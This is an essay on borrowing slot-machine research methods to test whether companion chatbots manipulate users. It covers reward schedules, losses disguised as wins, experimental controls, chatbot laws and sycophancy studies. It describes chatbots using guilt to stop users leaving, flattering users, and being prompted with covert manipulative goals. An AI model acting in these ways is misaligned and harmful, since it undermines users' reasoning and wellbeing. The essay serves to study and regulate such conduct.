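# Using Gambling-Harm Experiments to Test Chatbots for Manipulation

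## How slot machines work on players, and how chatbots differ

Psychologists who study gambling run controlled experiments in which they change one property of a slot machine, such as a sound or a payout rule, and record how people play. Companion chatbots are conversational AI products offered as a friend, partner or confidant, and researchers have begun to ask whether some of them keep people talking through manipulation. Manipulation here means influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning, rather than by giving them reasons or real value. The gambling experiments provide methods for testing this, but researchers designed those methods for slot machines, which chatbots only partly resemble.

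### A modern slot machine

A slot machine takes a stake, spins a set of reels marked with symbols, and pays if the symbols land in certain combinations. On current machines, the reels mainly display a result determined by a random number generator. According to *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019), the generator runs continuously through about 4.3 billion values, at roughly 1,000 a second. When the player bets, the machine takes the latest value and displays the corresponding reel positions. Practice doesn't improve the odds, and a near miss, a losing outcome that looks almost like a win, doesn't help the player predict the next spin.

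The return to player is the share of all stakes that a machine pays back over a very large number of spins. At a return of 88.9%, players get back 88.9 cents of each dollar staked, on average.

Many slot machines now let the player bet on several lines at once. Graydon (2017), in *The Player and The Machine*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Waterloo, describes the typical layout as five reels crossed by straight or zigzag lines. With so many lines in play, players can no longer tell from a glance at the symbols whether a spin won. A counter shows the credits gained, and the machine also signals the result with sound and light. It goes quiet after a spin that pays nothing. After any payout, it highlights the lines, animates the symbols and plays a jingle, even if the payout is smaller than the stake (a loss disguised as a win). Graydon reports that in simulations of one commercial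 game, the share of spins with this celebration rose from 15% with one line in play to 48% with 20 lines, while the share that left the player better off rose only from 15% to 18%.

Slot machines are also fast. Players see the result within seconds and can bet again at once, a combination researchers have long associated with gambling problems. Some players become so absorbed that they miss appointments or ignore hunger. Graydon also notes that Ontario's gambling helpline received more calls about slot machines than about any other form of gambling.

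### What an hour of play costs

Murch, Chu and Clark, in *Measuring the Slot Machine Zone with Attentional Dual Tasks*, put an unmodified commercial machine in a laboratory at the University of British Columbia. It had three reels and 20 lines. Participants bet one cent on every line, so each spin cost $0.20, and the return to player was 88.9%. The student participants pressed the button once every 3.69 seconds on average. From these figures the hourly cost follows:

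- 3,600 seconds ÷ 3.69 ≈ 976 spins
- 976 × $0.20 ≈ $195 staked
- $195 × (1 − 0.889) ≈ $22 lost

A player can bet $195 in an hour without bringing that much money, because the machine returns most of each stake as credit, which the player bets again.

The $22 figure is probably too high for real sessions on this machine at this bet. Murch and colleagues excluded gaps of more than ten seconds when they calculated the pace, because the machine sometimes interrupts play with long bonus features. Their participants started with $40 and had an average of $32.85 left after half an hour. That is a loss of $7.15, while the calculation predicts almost $11. The smaller loss corresponds to about 322 spins in the half hour instead of 488, though luck also affects the average. Individual results varied widely, with players finishing with between $6.03 and $72.80. A player is therefore unlikely to notice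 the 11% edge during a session, even though it is reliable over thousands of spins.

### Reinforcement, random-ratio schedules and extinction

Psychologists call a consequence a reinforcer if it makes the behaviour that came before it more frequent. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever presses it more often, so the food is a reinforcer. On a slot machine, the behaviour is pressing the spin button and the reinforcer is a win. The machine's jingles may also come to reinforce pressing the button because they accompany wins, although Pisklak and colleagues point out that pairing a signal with a reward does not always have this effect.

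Slot machines follow a random-ratio schedule, which rewards each response with a fixed probability. If 15% of spins win, a player who has just lost ten times in a row still has a 15% chance of winning the next spin. Such runs are common, since any ten spins have about a 20% chance (0.85^10) of containing no win. Many players believe that a string of losses makes a win "due". As Graydon explains, they treat the machine as if it ran on a variable-ratio schedule, where the number of responses needed for a reward varies around a set average.

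Extinction is the decline of a behaviour after its rewards stop. If a vending machine takes a coin and delivers nothing, the customer may try once more and then walk away. A gambler has much more trouble telling that a slot machine has stopped paying, because ten losing spins look like ordinary bad luck. In an extinction test, researchers let a person play and win for a while, stop all rewards without warning, and measure how long the person keeps responding. This measures persistence, which means continued use after the person would lose nothing by stopping.

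### The Problem Gambling Severity Index

Researchers usually use the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) to check whether people who play longer in an experiment also have trouble with gambling outside the laboratory. The PGSI is a nine-item questionnaire, answered on a scale from "never" to "almost always". One item is, "Has gambling caused you any health problems, including stress or anxiety?" A total score of 0 indicates a non-problem gambler, 1–2 low risk, 3–7 moderate risk, and 8 or more high risk.

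The index separates groups well enough to be useful. Murch and colleagues recorded an average score of 1.05 among their students and 5.57 among 30 slot players recruited from the community, seven of whom were in the high-risk band. Researchers can also use the index to check a laboratory measure against people's experience outside the lab. If people with higher scores behave differently at the machine, the measure probably captures something relevant to harm.

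A score on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) cannot show that the machine caused the harm. Murch and colleagues warn that low mood or a general difficulty with attention could explain their correlations by producing both the high score and the unusual behaviour during play. A PGSI score describes the person and is the same whichever machine that person uses, so any claim about a design feature (a property that the maker can change) has to come from an experiment that varies the feature. The researchers also turned away students who scored above 7 and community players who had already tried to cut down, so the people of most concern are underrepresented. Because the PGSI's items are about gambling, a study of chatbots needs a different scale for the same purpose.

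### Companion chatbots and their income

Replika, Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz are among the best-known companion apps. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) distinguishes them from general assistants such as ChatGPT by their promise of a continuing relationship, whether friendship, romance or emotional support. Most let the user choose among many characters, while Replika offers a single companion. The apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising.

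Estimates of how many people use chatbots for companionship depend heavily on the question asked. In February 2026, 4% of US adults said they used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) reports that 27% of adult internet users use AI for social or emotional interactions, and that a third of that group regard the AI as a friend. The Elon figure also covers entertainment and relationship advice, as Elon University's *Elon research on Americans’ use of AI companions* explains, and it concerns mainstream systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The numbers are higher among young people. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*,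 reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people in which 33% said they had an AI companion. Much companionship evidently takes place on products not sold as companions, and a test that covered only dedicated companion apps would miss it.

Character.AI's finances became public when the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Families had sued it, saying their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reports figures from the chief executive's sworn declaration to the court. The app had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of around 120 minutes a day on it. Revenue in August 2026 was $5.3 million, or about 44 cents per monthly user, with $2.8 million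 from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising. The company was losing $8–9 million a month.

The app earned far less per hour of use than a slot machine. If all 12 million people had spent two hours on the app every day in August, the company would have earned about 0.7 cents per hour of use. The true number of hours may be far lower, because the declaration does not make clear who counts as active on a given day. But even at a tenth of those hours, the company would have earned only 7 cents per hour, compared with a calculated $22 for the laboratory slot machine.

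De Freitas and colleagues argue that subscriptions, purchases and advertising all reward longer engagement. This seems right for advertising, since more time in the app means more room for ads. It is less clear for subscriptions, because a subscriber pays the same for ten minutes as for ten hours, while computing costs rise with every conversation. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) connects these costs to the company's failure. A business that relies on subscriptions wants users to renew, but may lose money on those who talk all night. A casino, by contrast, expects to profit from each additional spin. Chatbot companies therefore have a commercial motive to prolong conversations, but its strength depends on how they make money, and the business model alone is not enough to infer manipulation.

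### Four properties that make slot machines easy to study

Slot machines suit experiments unusually well because their outcomes are discrete, each has a known money value, players repeat the same act thousands of times, and the program stays fixed. Conversations have these properties to very different degrees.

A spin has a clear beginning and end, so an experimenter can record to a fraction of a second when the outcome arrived and what the player did next. Chat messages are also discrete, and software can count and time them, but the reward inside a message is harder to locate. A reply may comfort someone in its third sentence, or prove useful only the next day. Some events in a chat are easier to identify, and the best documented is the farewell. De Freitas and colleagues searched conversations from three sources for 60 common parting expressions. Depending on the source, 11.5% to 23.2%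 of conversations contained at least one, and among the longest conversations more than half did. Organising a test around such an event gives an experimenter some of the precise timing that a spin provides.

Monetary gains and losses have almost no equivalent in a chatbot conversation. With a slot machine, a researcher can compare the stake with the payout to determine whether the player gained or lost, and so can show when the player's feeling about the result is mistaken. A chatbot's reply has no individual price, since any subscription fee covers a whole month. There is also no agreed way to weigh the time a user spends, or the sleep they lose, against comfort or amusement. Researchers need an independent measure of gain before they can claim that a chatbot makes a loss feel like a gain.

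Chatbot studies also get far fewer trials from each person than slot machine studies do. In one of the data sets that De Freitas and colleagues used, 314 participants talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day over a week and produced 2,198 conversations, about seven each. Only 259 of these contained a farewell, fewer than one per participant. At one spin every 3.69 seconds, a gambler would play more than 1,700 spins in the same time. Slot machine studies can therefore compare one person's reactions across hundreds of wins and losses, while chatbot studies of rare events must compare groups of people and need many more participants.

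A slot machine's payout table is the same for every player, so the laboratory in British Columbia could test all its participants on one machine with a known return. A chatbot bases its replies on what the user has written, so two people who open with the same sentence soon have different conversations. The product also changes over time, which makes it harder to repeat an experiment on the same app a year later. For example, Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, and De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported something like grief.

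### What a chatbot has that a slot machine lacks

Long use, by itself, is much weaker evidence of harm for a chatbot than for a slot machine. Each additional hour on a slot machine loses the player money on average, so a gambling researcher can treat prolonged play as harmful, at least financially. An additional hour with a chatbot may benefit the user. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness, largely because people felt heard.

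A chatbot can also adapt its words to what a particular person has disclosed, whereas a slot machine plays the same jingle to everyone. This lets the chatbot help people better, but also pressure them more precisely. De Freitas and colleagues raise the related problem of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and echo their beliefs, which can arise when developers train a model on users' preferences.

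Finally, a chatbot speaks as a social partner. According to research that De Freitas and colleagues review, people who treat a machine as a social agent disclose more to it, trust it more and comply with it more readily. They also say goodbye to it, as they would not to a slot machine, and a reply can pressure them to stay by making it feel rude to leave. De Freitas and colleagues regard this kind of pressure as distinct from the reward loops of gambling. If they are right, a chatbot could pass every test based on reinforcement and still manipulate people when they try to leave.

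## What a test must show, and how to hold a chatbot constant

A reply that keeps someone chatting may be manipulative or just a good reply. To tell which, a researcher needs a definition of manipulation that they can check in an experiment, and two versions of a chatbot that differ in one known way.

### Manipulation, persuasion, coercion and nudging

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion relies on facts, sound reasons and openness about the goal, and it works only if the evidence holds up to the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses that scrutiny, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is a kind of manipulation.

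Coercion restricts a person's options by force, while nudging changes how the options are laid out. A companion app that threatened to delete a user's chat history unless they came back every day would be close to coercion. An app with a large "keep talking" button and a small exit button would be nudging. A chatbot that answers a goodbye with "I'll be all alone if you go" uses guilt. This is neither coercion nor nudging, because the user can still leave as easily as before.

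Manipulation here contrasts with giving real value as well as with giving reasons, because a definition based only on reasons would be too strict for companion chatbots. A joke offers no evidence for anything, but people who stay because they enjoy the jokes are not being manipulated. Appeals to emotion are not automatically manipulative either. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarises European Commission guidelines under which lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions, as long as it explains the AI system's objectives and how it works.

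Akbulut and colleagues also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done by the attempt to manipulate, so it occurs even if the user ignores the message. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the user believes or does in a way that is bad for them. Researchers can look for attempts in a transcript, but they need human participants to measure outcomes.

### "Significant harm" in the EU AI Act

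Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive AI techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, assessing the harm means considering its severity, cumulative effects and scale, how vulnerable the affected people are, and whether the damage can be reversed.

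The article does not require proof that anyone meant to distort behaviour. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers extended the ban to cases where the distortion is only an effect of the system. This helps experimenters, who can measure an effect but not a company's motives.

Experiments are much less suited to testing the harm condition. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes in their own studies below "significant harm" because inflicting real harm on participants would be indefensible. They also say that small individual harms may add up to a large one across society. An experiment can therefore support a claim that a product is likely to cause significant harm, but the claim also needs an argument that the small measured effect implies a large one outside the laboratory.

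### A three-part standard

The standard proposed here is not a legal test. It combines the definitions above with the causal reasoning of the slot machine experiments. To conclude that a design feature manipulates people harmfully, an experiment should establish:

1. **Cause:** the feature changes what people do.
2. **Mechanism:** it does so through misperception, pressure or weakened control, and not by giving people more value.
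3. **Cost:** people end up worse off, or act against an intention they had stated.

This standard is stricter than a test for process harm because it excludes failed attempts, which change nobody's behaviour. It is looser than Article 5 because the harm can be small. It also excludes manipulation that benefits its target, such as a lie that gets someone to see a doctor. Such a lie is still a process harm, but it falls outside a study of how products damage people.

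A randomized experiment can show that a chatbot feature makes people stay longer, but session length alone doesn't show why they stayed. Suppose a company randomly assigns half its users to a chatbot that ends every reply with a question, and average sessions rise from 20 minutes to 28. Because the assignment was random, the questions very likely caused the increase. But three users could each stay the same eight extra minutes for different reasons. One finds that the questions help her plan a difficult conversation with her sister. Another wants to leave but feels rude ignoring a question. A third had meant to be asleep by eleven and lost track of time.

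To separate these cases, researchers can ask people beforehand when they intend to stop, ask them afterwards to estimate how long they talked, and ask the next day whether the time was worth it. A stronger approach is to remove the suspected cause. If a visible clock eliminates the extra eight minutes, users had probably lost track of time. If the line "you can leave without answering" eliminates them, pressure is the better explanation. Neither result would be conclusive, because a clock or a reminder may prompt people to stop for other reasons. Researchers should therefore put the reminder in both versions and check whether it shortens sessions more in the version with questions.

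A broken intention is also weak evidence of manipulation by itself. People who planned to chat for ten minutes may stay for thirty because the conversation was better than they expected. The broken intention matters only if the study also shows that something other than the conversation's value kept them there.

### Four ways to change one feature

A researcher can vary the questions, or any other feature, by inserting scripted messages, changing the system prompt, applying a steering vector or fine-tuning the model.

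With scripted messages, software detects a chosen event, such as a goodbye or the twentieth message, and replaces the model's reply with prewritten text. Everyone in a condition sees the same words at the same point. The farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues varied the chatbot's reply when users said goodbye. The inserted text becomes part of the conversation, and the model may later build on it or apologise for it, so measurements taken soon after the insertion are the easiest to interpret.

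A system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. Akbulut and colleagues used two, both of which gave the model a covert goal. One told the model to pursue that goal with specific manipulative cues. The other didn't ask for such cues, and told the model not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. The prompts appear to differ in both the request for cues and the ban on deception, so either could cause a difference in results. Even a simple instruction can have side effects. For example, a model told to end with a question may also write longer replies or become friendlier.

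A steering vector changes a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing text. The researcher adds λ*v* to the activations, where *v* is a direction associated with some trait and λ sets the dose. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) trained such a vector for relationship-seeking behaviour in Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose weights are public. They made five versions of the model, from λ = −1 (cold and formal) to λ = +1 (warm and eager for a relationship), with the unmodified model at zero. They chose steering over prompting because it gives a more reliable dose and participants' instructions are less likely to override it.

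Kirk and colleagues can adjust how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship with the user, but they define relationship-seeking broadly. It includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. Their design can show what these behaviours do together at different strengths, but not whether simulated emotion matters more than humour.

Fine-tuning means training the model further on example conversations, which changes its weights. To make a chatbot that asks questions, a researcher would train one copy on replies that end in questions. The researcher would also train a second copy on the same replies with the questions removed, because any additional training can alter a model's style. Fine-tuning is the least precise of the methods, since the examples may teach the model unintended habits.

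| Method | Precision | Realism | Resistance to what the user says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted message | Exact wording and timing | Good at routine moments, poor if the text ignores the conversation | The message is fixed, but later replies are not |
| System prompt | Moderate, because the model interprets it | High, since products can use prompts too | Weakest, because a user may talk the model out of it |
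| Steering vector | Fine control of dose, but often over a broad trait | Depends on the dose | Strong |
| Fine-tuning | Lowest | High, since products can use fine-tuned models | Usually strong |

A scripted message is the best choice for a brief event such as a farewell. A trait that runs through weeks of conversation calls for a steering vector or fine-tuning, both of which require access to the model itself. An outside researcher who can use a model only through a company's interface will usually have to rely on prompts and scripts.

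### Comparison conditions

Akbulut and colleagues gave participants in their control condition static information cards instead of a chatbot. The cards favoured one option, as the chatbots did, so the comparison shows how much conversation adds to one-sided information. Cards would not work as the control in a study of persistence, because people have little reason to linger over them. Such a study needs a matched neutral version of the chatbot, which uses the same model and gives replies of similar length, speed and warmth, but lacks the feature being tested. If the feature is ending replies with a question, the neutral version could end them with a statement of about the same length.

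Studies of rewards also need a yoked control. Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-five chance of warmly praising Ana each time she reveals something personal. Ben, who is paired with her, receives the same praise at the same points in his own session, regardless of what he has just written. If people in Ana's position disclose more than people in Ben's, the likely explanation is that praise for Ana's group depended on their disclosures, since both groups received the same amount.

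Yoking is harder with a chatbot than with a machine that dispenses coins. The praise has to be general enough to fit almost anywhere, because "It took courage to tell me that" makes no sense after a question about pasta. If Ben leaves early, he misses the rest of Ana's rewards. One solution is to fix the length of the reward phase, then add a period when both can leave whenever they like.

People's differing responses to praise also create a statistical problem. Someone in Ana's position who responds strongly to praise discloses more, earns more praise and then discloses still more, while a partner who doesn't care for praise receives the same extra amount with no effect. This feedback can create a gap between the groups even if nobody learned anything from the link between disclosure and praise. Researchers can reduce the problem by pairing people who reacted similarly to praise in a trial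 session.

A yoked control does not show whether unpredictability matters, because Ana's and Ben's rewards are both unpredictable. To test whether it does, researchers should compare praise after every fifth disclosure with praise given at random after one disclosure in five. Both schedules give praise at the same average rate, but only the first lets people learn when the next reward is due.

### Checking and freezing the model

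Before the main experiment, researchers need to confirm that the model behaves as planned. Kirk and colleagues ran a calibration study in which 297 people used the different versions. Relationship-seeking behaviour increased steadily with λ, with no significant decline in the coherence of the replies. Coherence needs checking because users might abandon a strongly steered chatbot just for writing badly. During the experiment, raters who do not know the conditions should also score a sample of transcripts, since a supposedly neutral model may start asking questions or pleading on its own. Participants whose chatbot did not behave as planned should stay in the analysis in their randomly assigned group, because removing them could leave groups that contain different kinds of people.

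The unmodified model may not be a neutral baseline. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score 100 models, released from 2023 to 2025, for relationship-seeking on the same 100 prompts. The median model from 2025 matched their Llama at λ = 0.28, so a typical new model was warmer than the unmodified version in their experiment. A study that compares a very warm chatbot with a cold one may find a large effect, but we could learn little from it about the effect of making today's typical chatbot slightly warmer.

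Holding a chatbot constant, or freezing it, means keeping the same weights, system prompt, memory rules and settings throughout the study. Researchers can store a model with public weights indefinitely, but a company may withdraw a model it hosts. A frozen chatbot can still give different replies to the same message, because most models choose words partly at random.

Memory makes a chatbot harder to hold constant, because a chatbot that stores past conversations becomes a somewhat different product for each user. Kirk and colleagues handled this by randomly assigning whether the model could see a participant's earlier chats. Switching memory off for everyone would be simpler, but it would remove one of the defining features of a companion chatbot.

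### Products that keep changing

A laboratory chatbot that stays unchanged throughout a study gives clear evidence, but nobody uses it outside the lab. Testing a commercial app shows how a real product behaves, but the company may update it during the study, and outsiders generally cannot switch a single feature on or off. The company can avoid much of this problem by randomly assigning features to real users, though it then controls both the test and the publication of the results.

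Outside researchers can still make updates less of a problem by testing every condition in the same weeks, so that an update affects all the groups and is less likely to look like an effect of the feature. They can also send the app a fixed set of test prompts every day from new accounts to detect when its behaviour shifts. I would trust a result most if it appeared first in a frozen replica and then in the live app, perhaps in a smaller study.

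Adaptation to the individual is a more basic problem, because an app that uses guilt only on the users who respond to it could do more harm than a laboratory chatbot that tries it on everyone. Researchers could test this with a variant of the yoked control, giving some people a chatbot adapted to them and others one adapted to somebody else. If the personal version keeps people talking longer, the adaptation is responsible, but researchers would still have to show that the chatbot did so by pressuring people and not by being more helpful.

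A California law, SB 1119 (text in CalMatters, 2026), requires operators to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. An operator that relies only on public benchmarks must explain why it ran no other evaluations. The requirement starts on 1 July 2027 and does not prescribe experiments with people.

### Unpredictable rewards in chatbot law

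Lawmakers have borrowed an idea from research on reinforcement. Early versions of California's SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to avoid giving users rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), a history of the bill, shows that the clause first protected minors and later covered all users. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025) gives an unsolicited "I miss you" as an example of what the clause was meant to stop.

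The clause is missing from the summary of the version dated 4 September 2025, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), approved that October, contains no rule on rewards or engagement. It requires notices that the chatbot is artificial, a protocol for suicidal users, and break reminders for minors every three hours. The reason for the deletion is unclear. In the committee's July analysis, the trade groups object to the definition of a companion chatbot, the cost of audits and the right to sue, but do not mention rewards.

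Other states did enact such rules, though only for minors. The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1297* (2026), which takes effect in July 2027, bars operators from giving minors "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" with the intent to increase engagement. The Nebraska Legislature considered a bill with the same wording, and parts of it went into LB 525, which became law in April 2026. A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Conversational AI Services Act*, also copies the clause.

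Oregon's law is broader. *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from giving minors rewards or affirmations, "either on a variable schedule or otherwise", to reinforce behaviour or maximise their time on the app. It also covers simulated distress and appeals to guilt when a minor wants to leave. WashU Law lists the bill's effective date as 1 January 2027.

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that California returned to the subject with SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 with OpenAI's support. By default, the law limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day. Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from discouraging breaks, telling children they need to return frequently, or flattering them excessively, but this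 list does not include unpredictable rewards.

These laws call for different evidence. Unpredictability is central to Idaho's rule, so the comparison between random and regular praise is directly relevant, but it is uncertain whether praise counts as a reward similar to points. Oregon's rule names affirmations and applies to any schedule, so a researcher could compare praise with no praise. Both rules also depend on the operator's intent. An experiment on users cannot establish intent, but design documents and the company's own test results might.

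## Testing whether people mistake a loss for a gain

Praise, which Oregon's law restricts for minors, can mislead people as well as keep them talking. A user who is told "you're making real progress" after every message may believe it even when nothing has improved. Slot machines encourage a similar mistake about money, and gambling researchers have measured it by comparing what players believed they had won with what they actually won.

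### A celebrated loss

Lucky Larry's Lobstermania is a slot machine with five reels and up to 15 lines. Suppose a player bets five credits on every line, 75 credits in all, and three clams line up. The machine pays 25 credits, so the player has lost 50 credits, or $2.50 at five cents a credit. The machine still outlines the clams, counts up the payout and plays a chime.

*Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2010) analyses all 259,440,000 possible outcomes of the game, using design documents obtained through a freedom of information request. With one line in play, 5.1% of spins win and there are no disguised losses. With 15 lines, 14.2% of spins win, 18.4% are losses disguised as wins, and 67.4% pay nothing. The machine therefore chimes on 32.6% of spins, and 56% of those spins are losses. A player who counted every chime as a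 win would count more than twice the true number of wins.

### Skin conductance and heart rate

Dixon and colleagues tested whether people react to disguised losses as they do to wins. They recruited 46 students who had not played a casino slot machine in the past year. Experienced gamblers might already have learned to respond to the sounds, which would have biased the result in the predicted direction. The researchers gave each student $200 to put into a real Lobstermania machine and had them bet the maximum on every spin for two 15-minute sessions. They measured the time between heartbeats, as well as skin conductance responses, brief rises in the skin's electrical conductance that indicate arousal.

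Forty students gave usable skin conductance data. Their responses to wins and disguised losses were of similar size, and both were larger than their responses to plain losses. The statistical evidence for a difference among the three outcomes is modest (*F*(2, 78) = 3.31, *p* < 0.05), and the type of outcome accounted for about 8% of the variation. Finding no difference between wins and disguised losses also does not show that responses to them are the same, especially with 40 people. Because the analysis left out responses below a minimum size, it compares how strong the responses were when they occurred, not how often they occurred.

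Heart rate followed a different pattern. The heart tends to slow briefly when something unusual catches our attention, and the researchers expected it to slow most after wins, less after disguised losses and least after plain losses. In the 39 students with usable recordings, only the response to real wins differed from the responses to the other outcomes.

Later studies had mixed results. In Dixon, Collins and colleagues (2015), *Using Sound to Unmask Losses Disguised as Wins in Multiline Slot Machines*, the pattern for the two measures reversed. Skin conductance responses to disguised losses resembled those to plain losses, while the heart slowed after disguised losses as it did after wins. Myles, Bennett and Newall (2026), in *Cue the sad trombone*, also cite two physiological studies from other groups with null results. However, Myles, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *Losses disguised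 as wins evoke the reward-positivity event-related potential*, recorded the brain activity of 32 people and found a stronger reward signal after disguised losses than after clear ones. People's bodies probably distinguish disguised losses from plain losses in some way, but no single measure has shown this reliably. A chatbot test that used skin conductance to detect a false sense of gain would therefore be based on weak evidence.

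### How many wins players remember

The evidence from players' own judgements is more consistent. *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2013) tested 96 gamblers, most of them recruited at the entrance to an Ontario slots venue. Each gambler played a block of 200 spins on a simulator with the sound on and another 200 with it off, and the order varied between people. Each block had 28 wins, 28 disguised losses and 144 plain losses. The winning animations appeared in both blocks.

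Afterwards the researchers asked players how many spins had won them more than they wagered. The average answer was 33 with the sound off and 36 with it on. These were overestimates of 18% and 29%, according to an erratum by Dixon and colleagues (2013), which corrected the original article's figures of 15% and 24%.

The sound therefore raised players' estimates by about three wins in 200 spins. Players who counted every disguised loss as a win would have answered 56. The average answer was only 36, but it may combine some people who counted nearly all the disguised losses with others who guessed low. Moderate-risk and problem gamblers gave higher estimates than the rest, but the sound did not have a detectably larger effect on them. The study therefore does not show that celebratory sounds mislead vulnerable players more.

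Of the 91 players who stated a preference, 66 also preferred the block with sound, and five said without being asked that they had won more in it, although they had won exactly the same amount in both.

Players' behavior at the machine also suggests that they mistake some losses for gains. Graydon reviews an experiment on the post-reinforcement pause, the delay between an outcome and the next spin, which is usually longer after larger wins. Players paused for about as long after a two-credit payout on a 20-credit bet as after a two-credit payout on a one-credit bet, though the first loses 18 credits and the second gains one. In another experiment, players pressed the button equally hard after disguised losses and small wins, and harder than after plain losses. Graydon also let players try games that differed in payback and in whether they contained disguised losses, and found that disguised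 losses attracted players to a game.

### Replacing the celebration

If the celebration causes the mistake, changing the celebration should correct it. In a 2015 experiment, Dixon and colleagues randomly assigned 157 people to three versions of a simulator. The standard version celebrated disguised losses, the second was silent after them, and the third played a negative sound after both disguised and plain losses. After 300 spins, participants looked at 20 outcomes and said whether each was a win or a loss.

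In the standard version, most people called the disguised losses wins and overestimated how often they had won. With the negative sound, most people classified the losses correctly, and their estimates of how often they had won were close to the truth. *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour* (Scarfe, Stange and Dixon, 2020) reports that silence reduced the errors only slightly, and that the change in how many people recognised the losses was not significant. The animations alone may have been enough to make the losses look like wins.

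Scarfe and colleagues then tested behaviour by having 73 students play 200 spins with the standard sounds and 200 with negative sounds after every loss. The negative sounds made pauses after disguised losses shorter, more like pauses after plain losses. A second experiment, which played the negative sound only after disguised losses, had similar effects. But the negative sounds lowered win estimates only among people who heard them in their second session. In the first experiment, participants gave both estimates after the second session, so their memory of one session may have affected their estimate for the other. Using a separate group for each condition avoids this problem, and I would do the same when testing chatbots.

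Explaining disguised losses to players also works. In Graydon's study, a short educational animation eliminated their extra overestimation of wins. This suggests they had mistaken losses for wins, because players who merely enjoyed the jingles would have had no reason to change their count after learning what the jingles meant.

### Britain's ban on celebrating losses

Britain's Gambling Commission acted on this research. Its *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)* forbid online casino games from celebrating a return no larger than the stake. The rule first covered slots and has applied to all online casino games since 17 January 2025. In its *Consultation response* on the original rule, the Commission argued that signalling wins more often than they happen could put players in a "hot state" linked to harm.

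Myles, Bennett and Newall checked compliance in early 2024, when the rule already applied to slots. They placed 1,904 bets with their own money on 26 popular online slots. Seventeen of the games played sounds associated with a win after returns below the stake. Many used part of the winning jingle or a shorter version of it. The researchers then asked 400 British slot players to classify recordings from the games, mixed with everyday sounds such as a game-show fanfare and a sad trombone. On average, the players heard 15 of the 19 sounds that followed below-stake returns as good news.

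The wording of the Commission's guidance is part of the problem. It defines celebration as using effects "associated with a win", so a game can play a cheerful tune after a disguised loss as long as real wins have a different tune. Myles and colleagues suggest banning sound after disguised losses, but they acknowledge that silence may not be enough, given the 2015 results.

A rule against chatbot flattery could fail in the same way. A developer might remove "great question" but keep other phrases that imply users are doing well. Developers could better define what the rule covers by adapting the listening task. They would show replies to people who do not know the study's purpose and ask whether each reply signals success.

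### Do flattering replies seem better than they are?

Several experiments since 2025 have measured how people respond to sycophantic chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that people rated sycophantic replies about conflicts with others 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. The same replies made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. This suggests harm, but it does not establish that the ratings were mistaken, since some participants may have been right about their conflicts.

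More flattery does not always earn better ratings. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), perceived quality rose from critical replies to neutral or affirming ones, then fell for sycophantic ones. Perceived warmth peaked at the affirming level. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two flattering versions and an "objective" one that put accuracy before agreement. After discussing policy questions, 200 participants rated the objective chatbot lower on respect and satisfaction than the other three, but did not rate the flattering versions above the ordinary one. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, which may explain why more flattery did not improve the ratings.

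Naveed and Fain also had 198 other people revise emails with one of the four chatbots, and found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. The ratings and the emails came from different people doing different tasks, so the results don't show that users undervalued the objective chatbot or overvalued the flattering ones. The prompts also did not separate tone from agreement, so the objective chatbot's ratings may partly reflect a colder tone.

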